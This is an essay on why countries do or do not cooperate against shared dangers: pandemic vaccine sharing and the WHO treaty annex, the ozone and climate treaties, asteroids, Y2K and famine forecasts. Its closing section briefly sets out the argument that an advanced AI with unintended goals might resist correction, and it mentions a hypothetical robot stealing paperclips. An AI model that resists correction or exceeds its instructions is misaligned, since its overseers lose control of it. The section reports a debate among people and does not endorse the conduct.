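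Many of those who stayed at home were young and at little risk themselves, so their sacrifice largely protected others. They had other reasons to comply, including fear, police fines and a scheme that paid most of the wages of people who could not work. Compliance became harder as the rules grew more complicated and began to differ between the UK's four nations. Reports that ministers and their advisers had broken the rules then damaged public confidence in the government.

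## Covid-19 between countries: national interest, vaccine sharing and the pandemic treaty

When people stayed at home in 2020, the strangers they protected were mostly in their own country. Governments did far less for people abroad, even though a continuing outbreak anywhere could produce variants that spread everywhere. Free riding explains some of this. Nationalist framing, which presents a shared danger as a contest between countries or as another country's fault, probably explains some of the rest.

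### How nationalist framing works

A government that sees a contest cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rivals, as well as about its own gain. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988:

value of an agreement = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

where *k* measures how much the government minds falling behind. Suppose a joint vaccine programme would bring one country a benefit of 4 and its rival a benefit of 10. If *k* is 0, the first government values the programme at 4 and joins. If *k* is 1, it values the programme at −2 and refuses, though its people would be better off if it joined. A free rider hopes that the programme will go ahead at someone else's expense, whereas this government would rather it didn't go ahead at all. An even split would solve the problem, because each country would then value the programme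 at 7 whatever its *k*.

By this reasoning, rivalry should matter less for an existential threat, because a catastrophe that destroys both sides leaves neither ahead. But a government that expects to survive may still care about its position afterwards.

Blaming outsiders makes paying for prevention look like paying for someone else's mistake. It also gives a country that discovers an outbreak a reason not to report it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Those governments were trying to protect their people, but in South Africa the restrictions looked like punishment for reporting the variant.

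Leaders can also appeal to their duty to put their own citizens first. This appeal requires no hostility towards anyone and is much harder to dismiss than blame or rivalry.

Appeals to national interest can sometimes increase spending on prevention. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that health officials and drug company executives wanted governments to treat preparedness as a national security asset. This argument might work in a country like Germany, whose draft budget raised defence spending while cutting funding for international health. But security budgets would probably fund stockpiles at home more readily than laboratories abroad.

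### How strongly voters favour their own country

Nair and Peyton (2022), in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, asked 1,751 Americans in April 2021 which of two imaginary people should get a vaccine. They randomly varied each person's country, age, job and medical risk. When the choice was between an American and a foreigner, being American raised a person's chance of selection by 20 percentage points, about as much as having a high rather than a low risk of serious illness. The gap was largest for Chinese recipients, whose chance was 26 points lower than an American's, and smallest for South Africans, at 13 points lower. Participants with more nationalist attitudes favored Americans more strongly.

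The preference had limits, as participants chose high-risk foreigners almost as often as low-risk Americans (49 percent compared with 52 percent). But 67 percent in the same survey said the United States should make sure it had enough vaccine even if people in developing countries had to wait longer.

Nair and Peyton also showed participants pairs of imaginary international agreements on sharing vaccines and measured how each feature of an agreement changed the chance that participants would choose it.

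| Change in the agreement | Effect on support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Costs each US household $5 instead of $1 | −7 |
| Costs each US household $20 instead of $1 | −18 |
| Includes 170 countries instead of 20 | +11 |
| Rich countries pay more than poor ones, instead of paying everything | about +7 |
| Vaccines go where most people are at risk, instead of to those able to pay | +11 |

These Americans behaved somewhat like the players in the laboratory games, who gave more when they expected others to give. But they were sensitive to small costs. Nair and Peyton note that $20 per household would raise only about $2.4 billion, while vaccinating 70 percent of the world would cost an estimated $50 billion. Paying 22 percent of that, the US share of mandatory WHO fees, would have cost about $92 per household. In a second survey, of 4,214 people, the most promising of five persuasive messages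 stressed the low cost and large economic benefits of vaccinating the world.

*Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 10,000 people in Germany in 2021 and found that most opposed global inequality in vaccination. Respondents supported contributions about as large as the most generous that any country had made, but probably still smaller than a successful global campaign needed.

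Both experiments measured the preferences that nationalist framing appeals to. They did not compare people who had heard a leader blame China with people who had not, so they do not show how much a leader can strengthen those preferences.

### Masks, medicines and blame

By late April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that banned or limited exports because of the pandemic. Most limits covered masks, gloves and other protective equipment, and some covered medicines. India, a leading maker of cheap generic drugs, restricted exports of 26 medicines and ingredients in early March, including paracetamol. These limits created something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Each one protected supplies at home, but nearly every country imports some medical goods, so most governments that imposed limits also lost from other countries' limits.

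Germany banned most exports of protective equipment on 4 March, while Italy was appealing to its neighbours for help. It lifted the ban about two weeks later, after the European Union (EU) had adopted common controls on exports to the rest of the world. The common controls therefore helped stop EU members from withholding supplies from each other, but only by moving the restriction to the EU's outer border.

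That month, the United States and China began blaming each other for the virus. On 12 March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, and four days later President Trump called it the "Chinese virus". The G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement on 25 March because the United States wanted the statement to use the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until 1 July to support a ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China could not agree whether to mention the WHO.

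Asking where the virus came from need not be nationalist, because the answer would help governments decide whether to spend more on regulating laboratories or the wildlife trade. But the answer might also show that China was at fault, which gave the Chinese government a reason to withhold evidence. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China responded with trade restrictions. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021, but China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers reported that they still lacked the data to settle the question. Accusations from other governments can't explain all of the secrecy, because police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about the disease before those accusations began.

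### Advance purchases and COVAX

Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccines by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14 percent of the world's population. Securing doses for one's own country first became known as "vaccine nationalism".

The WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It planned to start by supplying each country with enough for 20 percent of its people, and it aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries could join and still buy their own vaccines, and most did. COVAX had to raise money while those countries were already signing contracts, so its orders were placed behind theirs.

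COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain had begun vaccinating. COVAX was relying on an Indian manufacturer for much of its early supply, but in March, as a huge wave of infections began in India, the Indian government largely stopped vaccine exports. By September, Geissler and colleagues note, at least 72 percent of people were fully vaccinated in each of the ten leading countries and less than 2 percent in the ten furthest behind. COVAX delivered about 0.9 billion doses by the end of the year, less than half its target. It took until the end of 2023, when it closed, to reach nearly 2 billion.

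When India stopped exporting vaccines, it put its own citizens first, as rich countries did. Any government with vaccine factories and a severe outbreak at home would have faced similar pressure.

### How many deaths did unequal sharing cause?

In 2022 Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick used a model of 152 countries to estimate that if governments had shared vaccines according to need, about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021, and as many as 3.8 million fewer if rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London considered a more modest change, vaccinating at least 20 percent of people in every country by the end of 2021, as COVAX had intended. They estimated that this would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths, and that meeting the WHO's target of at least 40 percent would have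 prevented about 600,000.

The results differ so much mainly because the researchers imagined different policies. They all assume that poorer countries could have used the extra doses. Some would have struggled to, partly because donors sent doses that were about to expire. According to UNICEF, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021 alone, mostly for this reason. Many of these countries also record few of their infections and deaths, so researchers can't easily check how many people vaccines would have saved there.

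The 1.3 million figure is also based on the assumption that manufacturers would have made as many doses if rich countries had agreed from the start to share them. Defenders of national priority dispute this.

### The case for putting citizens first

Citizens pay taxes to their government and obey its rules, and they reasonably expect it to protect them. The bioethicists Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan argued that giving a country's own citizens limited priority is part of justice, so long as their government also recognises duties to people elsewhere. Another group of ethicists, led by Ezekiel Emanuel, proposed a limit to that priority, under which a government could keep the doses it needed to bring deaths down to the level of a bad flu season but should share the rest.

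On that standard, Britain was entitled to vaccinate its care home residents before sending doses abroad. It is much harder to justify vaccinating healthy teenagers while many nurses in Africa were still unprotected, as several rich countries did in mid-2021. In August the WHO asked countries to delay boosters so that others could give first doses, but several governments went ahead anyway.

The other defence is that national spending created much of the supply. The US government committed roughly $18 billion to vaccines and treatments in 2020, and companies built production lines before they had approval because governments had promised to buy the doses. Congress might have spent much less if Americans had received no priority. The factories later supplied other countries too, so even the countries supplied last may have received vaccines earlier than they would have without this spending.

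This is a good argument for letting the countries that pay go first, but it does little to justify keeping a surplus. Canada ordered several times as many doses as its population could use. Such orders were a reasonable precaution while any vaccine might fail, but once several had worked, rich countries could have given up their places in the queue for deliveries much sooner without reducing the supply.

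### What the Pandemic Agreement would change

Governments agreed in 2021 to negotiate a treaty meant to prevent a repeat of the failures of the Covid-19 response. The World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part in the final negotiating sessions that year.

The pandemic treaty's text is weak on hoarding and export limits. Under the version in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), governments "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed their needs in a pandemic, and are required only to "consider" setting aside for other countries some of what they buy. They also recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted and temporary.

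The treaty's firmest commitment concerns companies. Under Article 12, manufacturers that take part in a new system for sharing pathogens would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to give it access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least 10 percent of their production and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. A fifth of the roughly 9 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses given by the end of 2021 would have been 1.8 billion, about twice what COVAX delivered by then. That comparison assumes that every manufacturer takes part and that no government blocks exports the way India did.

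In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to develop the products. Negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

The agreement can't take effect without the annex, because under the adopting resolution (WHO, 2025) countries can sign it only after the Assembly has adopted the annex too. At least 60 must then ratify it, which could take years, according to Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. This prevents countries from bringing the rest of the treaty into force and leaving vaccine sharing for later, but it also allows a dispute over one article to hold up all the others.

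### What each side wants

The main dispute is between the EU on one side and an alliance of African countries and the 33-member Group for Equity on the other. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two sides' proposals as having much in common. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, identifiers for tracing each sample, and binding contracts. They differ over who controls the material and when a user's obligations begin.

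| | Africa Group's "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of samples and data | Stays with the countries that provide them, through national and regional centres | Existing laboratories and databases continue under shared rules |
| Obligations on users | Binding from the start, before access | Vary with the user and the purpose |
| Main fear | Sharing pathogens quickly and getting vaccines last, as with Covid-19 | Slowing research, burdening small companies and driving users out of the system |

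Both fears are reasonable. A country that has released a genetic sequence can't take it back, so it has little bargaining power left. It also has good reason to distrust promises to share vaccines, because governments are least willing to do so when their own people are dying. On the other hand, early research on a pathogen often leads to no product, and a laboratory that had to accept commercial terms first might look for the same sequence elsewhere.

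An older dispute suggests that a compromise is possible. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007, objecting that foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, in 2011, WHO members agreed on a framework that covered only one kind of virus. Under it, flu vaccine manufacturers promise products or other help in return for samples.

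### Why the annex is late

Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement, though its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). More rounds will follow in January, February and March. Governments reaffirmed the new target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The WHO will elect its next leader that month, and Patnaik expects the campaign to affect the talks (*Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, 2026).

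Fading urgency may be one reason for the delay. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who became co-chair in November, had warned that long talks would lose the people who were there at the beginning (*Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, Health Policy Watch, 2026). *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (allAfrica, 2026), written from Geneva and Brasília in June, began by reminding leaders of overflowing hospitals, a reminder they would hardly have needed in 2021. Pressure seems to affect the pace of talks. Some observers told Greenup and colleagues that funding cuts and the US departure may have made delegations more constructive in early 2025.

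But governments that had lost interest would probably not have held nine formal rounds in sixteen months. Pathogen sharing was already among the most contentious subjects before 2025, when memories of the pandemic were fresher, and a fast-growing Ebola outbreak in 2026 did not end the deadlock. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The report was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours stronger benefit-sharing.

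A real conflict over who benefits fits the details of the talks better. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries want access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without promising vaccines in such an emergency. Mpox caused such an emergency in 2024, when African countries were short of vaccine. Many developed countries also want others to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. One delegate from a developing country replied that without early benefits "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials". This is direct evidence of a government making its contribution depend on what others contribute.

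The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, gave a different explanation, saying that the annex was "ideologically driven" and that the whole agreement was hostage to it (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). A week later, Indonesia replied for the Group for Equity that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Most positions match material interests, since the EU has large drug companies and most African countries import their vaccines. But the Group for Equity also includes China and India, which make vaccines on a huge scale, so interests as producers can't explain every position, and resentment over Covid-19 probably matters too.

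Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, claimed that the WHO pandemic agreement violated the sovereignty of member states, and Slovakia forced a committee vote the day before the agreement was adopted. The committee voted 124 to 0 in favour, with 11 abstentions, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Slovakia, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The text gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. Fear of the WHO explains why some governments may stay out of the agreement, but not why those that voted for it can't finish its annex.

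The other form is about control of pathogens. The agreement recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, and the Africa Group's model would let countries keep control of the samples and data they provide. Sovereignty in this form is hard to separate from the conflict over benefits, because control gives these countries something to bargain with. Fear of the WHO may become more important once the annex is finished and governments have to persuade parliaments and voters who took no part in the talks.

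## Comparison cases: distant dangers that countries did act on

Governments agreed the whole of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987 after nine months of formal talks, but they have spent more than a year on one annex to the pandemic treaty. Free riding, short terms of office and scientific doubt all existed in 1987 too, so none of them guarantees failure. Studying only failures can't show what else matters, because the successes may have had the same features.

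### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage it. CFCs drift slowly upwards until strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last for about a century, so most of the harm from a spray can comes long after someone throws it away.

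The science of ozone loss was far from settled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Two years earlier, British scientists had reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this "hole" and nobody knew what caused it, so the negotiators left it out of their discussions. They relied on models of a slower, worldwide loss that measurements had not yet confirmed. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced the first strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole. The US Senate then ratified the treaty unanimously, as Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator for the treaty, recalled in testimony to senators.

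The treaty at first required members only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They agreed to end it altogether in 1990, when the evidence was stronger. It also helped that few companies made the gases. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Substitutes were not ready in 1987. DuPont had stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped to produce the substitutes that later made it cheap to comply.

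The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks American self-interest was decisive. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits up to 2165, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if everyone complied and $1.4 trillion, or about 65 times the cost, if the United States acted alone. The EPA used a fairly low discount rate, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would have justified the cost. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concludes that the treaty did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and some other important countries gained by cutting CFCs whatever the rest did.

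The EPA's final figures can't have caused the decision, because the United States had already backed deep cuts in late 1986. Officials had argued over earlier estimates, though, and trade gave them another reason to want a treaty. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while European companies still sold cans containing them. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) describes the treaty as a way to impose on the rest of the world a level of protection that American companies already had to meet. In both accounts the United States served its own interest, but Militello's depends less on anyone believing the health estimates.

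Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs, wanted cheap refrigerators, and had more urgent health problems than skin cancer. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay the added costs. China and India joined after that. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop selling to them. An outsider loses little trade when the treaty has few members, but it loses most of its customers and suppliers once the United States, Europe and Japan belong. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. Trade limits can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. They also stop factories from moving to a country without such rules. Sunstein acknowledges that Barrett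 gives this enforcement more weight than he himself does. Barrett's account seems to explain better why the later members joined, and Sunstein's why the first ones did.

In 2007, Sunstein reported that 183 countries had ratified the treaty, emissions of the chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent, and their concentration in the air had been declining since 1994. Every UN member has now joined. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

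Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell quickly after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. In *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, Sprinz (2026) says only that ozone may be a "partial exception" to the poor record of such policies.

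### Two climate treaties

The United States led the effort on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Orszag and Dinan point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain did roughly the reverse, resisting early limits on CFCs and later supporting limits on greenhouse gases. A difference in costs and benefits can explain why the same country behaved so differently in the two cases more easily than a lasting national trait, such as impatient voters or a weak legislature. Nordhaus and the economist Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Sunstein doesn't vouch for such figures, which depend on disputed discount rates, but argues that American officials believed the treaty was a bad deal.

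Climate change may also benefit some countries, at least at first, through longer growing seasons or ice-free ports, whereas no country expected to gain from more ultraviolet light. In *The Worst of Times*, Magraw recalls helping to organise a 1990 conference on winners and losers from climate change, which displeased parts of the US government.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries to cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–12, but none for China, India and other developing countries. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by leaving, as Canada did in 2011. A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, though Sunstein had expected widespread violations. Nine of them complied only by using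 credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of Soviet industry, which happened before the treaty negotiations. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty changed what its members did.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each choose its own target. Members must report their progress and submit a new pledge every five years, but they face no penalty for missing one. Together they aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compared their latest pledges with the cuts needed to meet those goals, measuring both from 2025 emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes.

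| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Keeping warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after going above it | 18% | 45% |

UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a trivial amount, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The remaining emissions gap for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, in the summary reproduced by Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap would be 25 billion tonnes under UNEP's previous 1.5°C scenario, so most of the apparent improvement comes from accepting a higher peak temperature. The comparison was bleaker in another UN report that month, with pledges that would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035 when a 60 percent cut was necessary, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's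 needed*. That report measured cuts from 2019, when emissions were lower, and used a stricter path to 1.5°C.

Countries have nevertheless taken some action on climate change. Apolitical's *Off target*, a summary of UNEP's 2025 report, says projected warming has fallen by about a degree since the Paris Agreement, from nearly 4°C to just under 3°C. A draft decision from the COP31 climate summit (2026) compares "more than 4°C" before Paris with 2.6°C now. That overstates the change, because the first figure comes from only some of the earlier projections and the second assumes that governments keep all their promises. Under current policies, UNEP expects 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

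Projected warming has not fallen steadily either. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) reported that UNEP's estimate of warming if countries meet their pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C in 2024 to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025, with a change of method accounting for 0.1°C of the difference. The estimate was back at 2.6°C in 2026, after the United States had left the agreement.

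The whole degree can't be credited to the treaty. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago, so some of the old projections were probably too pessimistic. But solar panels became cheap partly because Germany subsidised them in the 2000s, when they were still expensive, and China then built huge factories. Both countries mostly wanted to help their own industries, but everyone else got a cheaper substitute for coal. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Global emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that, but they would have to fall to meet any of the goals.

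### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre wide could disrupt farming across the world, but one that size strikes only about once in half a million years. No politician can expect to benefit from preparing for it. Yet in 1998 NASA, the US space agency, accepted a goal set by Congress to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years, and it succeeded only a few years late. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found only about 40 percent by then.

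On 26 September 2022 NASA tested whether it could push an asteroid aside. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little over half a tonne, crashed into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. Each orbit had taken almost twelve hours, and NASA had defined success as changing that time by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes. The mission cost roughly $325 million, or about a dollar per American. Asteroid deflection is a best-shot good, which means that one successful effort is enough to protect everyone. At that price, one rich country can provide it without asking anyone else to pay.

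A real warning came soon afterwards. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes it as 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies, estimated a 1.3 percent chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 (*Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, 2025). The United Nations then formally notified all its members about an asteroid for the first time, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*.

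The odds rose to about 2 percent by 12 February and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put them at 0.004 percent. Astronomers expected this rise and fall. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. It keeps rising as the line shortens, then drops to almost nothing once the line no longer includes Earth. The odds would rise in the same way at first for an asteroid that was going to hit.

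The response cost little because the agencies had decided beforehand what each level of risk would justify. At 1 percent, IAWN would issue a warning and a group of space agencies would start to consider possible missions. Planning on the ground would begin only at 10 percent, according to the summary of a February 2025 IAWN meeting. So astronomers booked telescope time, but no city was evacuated. Research could also settle the question years before the possible impact, and waiting makes most sense in that situation.

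### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so in January 2000 many computers would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong, and Barrett thinks nobody will ever know whether the repairs were the reason.

Italy, Russia and South Korea started work on the Y2K bug late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but came through about as well. The economist John Quiggin cited such cases, along with small businesses and schools that had prepared little, to argue that much of the money was wasted. Australia alone had spent an estimated A$12 billion. Quiggin thought it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

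But the late starters benefited from other people's work. They used many of the same programs as everyone else, which the suppliers had already corrected. They could also learn from earlier tests which machines didn't need attention. Some relied less on computers. Their experience suggests that the last part of the spending in cautious countries achieved little, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. The fault was real, and it caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to get women's ages wrong and give more than 150 pregnant women incorrect results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

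Organisations did act in time, whether or not they spent too much. A bank that corrected its own systems kept most of the benefit, and would have faced angry customers and lawsuits if it had left them alone. And because the date was fixed, managers could not keep leaving the problem to their successors.

### The famine forecasts of the 1960s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He had reason to worry, since droughts in 1965 and 1966 had left India dependent on American grain. But new varieties of wheat were already spreading, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Fear of hunger had helped to motivate funding for the research behind those varieties, so prevention deserves some of the credit, but Ehrlich's forecast was still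 wrong because it said prevention could not work.

Fear of overpopulation did great harm. During India's state of emergency, officials sterilised more than 8 million people in the year to March 1977, many of them under threat of losing their pay, housing or rations. China limited most couples to one child from 1980. Foreign lenders and governments that shared the fear encouraged these policies, though Ehrlich did not cause them and India had promoted birth control since the 1950s.

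The main harm from this false alarm was coercion, largely of poor people who had not raised it, rather than the wasted money that economists usually count. Evidence strong enough to justify booking telescope time to check on an asteroid would not justify a coercive policy.

### What the successes had in common

| | Cost of acting | Who had to act | Visibility | Substitutes | Enforcement | Outcome |
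|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Low | A few producers, then nearly every country | Invisible until the 1985 reports of a "hole" | Ready within a few years | Trade limits and payments | CFCs nearly gone, ozone slowly recovering |
| Climate change | High | Nearly every country | Gradual, though disasters are visible | Good for electricity, poor for cement and flying | Weak under Kyoto, no penalties under Paris | Lower projected warming, goals still missed |
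| Asteroids | Very low | One capable country | Craters and occasional meteors | None | Unnecessary | Largest mostly found, one successful test |
| Year 2000 problem | High | Each organisation | Fixed date | Corrected software | Regulators, customers and lawsuits | Few failures, cause disputed |
| Famine forecasts | Severe harm to people | Each country | Droughts and food aid | Better crops | State coercion | Predicted famines did not come |

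Ozone depletion and climate change differ on almost every feature compared here, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Both involve a long delay between cause and harm. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* treats that delay as a strong influence on whether people act together, but countries still reached an agreement on ozone.

Fixing the year 2000 problem was expensive, but organisations kept the benefit of their own repairs. Asteroid defence benefits everyone, but it is cheap enough for one country to provide. By the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs by itself. In all three cases, those who acted first had good reason to do so even if nobody joined them. The later stage of the ozone treaty, when trade limits and payments brought in countries with less to gain, came closest to overcoming a real prisoner's dilemma.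 These cases are therefore much weaker evidence that countries can overcome such dilemmas than their number suggests.

### Do societies act only after a shock?

Shwom and Kopp (2019), in *Long-term risk governance*, reviewed research from economics, psychology, sociology and political science to find out when societies act before a crisis. They found fragmented theories and only a few tests, with mixed results, and suggested studying risks that societies had successfully addressed.

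Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025) reviews the idea of the focusing event, a disaster or discovery that suddenly draws attention to a problem. According to its summary, such an event leads to action only if enough experts and journalists already care about the subject and can explain what the event means. This is less pessimistic than the popular belief that societies act only after a catastrophe, since the event can be a smaller disaster that shows a larger one is possible while there is still time to act.

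The popular belief is too strong for these cases. The United States banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and no disaster preceded the work on the year 2000 problem. The hole had not visibly hurt anyone, and negotiators set it aside, but it probably did make the 1987 treaty more urgent. With asteroids, the first dramatic event was a comet that broke up and hit Jupiter in 1994, four years before NASA accepted its goal. Then in February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people. A UN committee happened to be meeting in Vienna that week to discuss proposals for international cooperation on asteroids, and those proposals led to the two groups that later handled 2024 YR4. NASA's budget for asteroid work roughly doubled within a year or so.

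A shock isn't enough either. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, yet most of the preparedness money experts requested afterwards never arrived. Climate change has brought repeated heatwaves and floods, including a European heatwave in 2003 that killed about 70,000 people, but global emissions still rose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* classes climate change as a slow-burning crisis, which has no clear beginning or end. No single flood proves that climate change has arrived. The remedy is also less obvious than after Chelyabinsk, when officials could pay for more telescopes. A flooded town needs relief and a higher flood wall, neither of which reduces emissions.

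## Models and arguments: does advanced AI pose the same coordination problem?

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is an existential threat, whereas hardly anyone disputed that losing the ozone layer would be a disaster. Those who think AI is a threat expect companies to build systems that outperform people at almost everything, including designing better AI. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Developers can't yet specify exactly what goals a system will end up with, or reliably check them afterwards. A system with the wrong goals might resist correction and be capable enough to succeed. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according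 to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to make factories noticeably more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. They also expect people to stay in control of AI, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be trusted with anything more important. They call catastrophic misalignment (AI with goals its makers did not intend) a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero.

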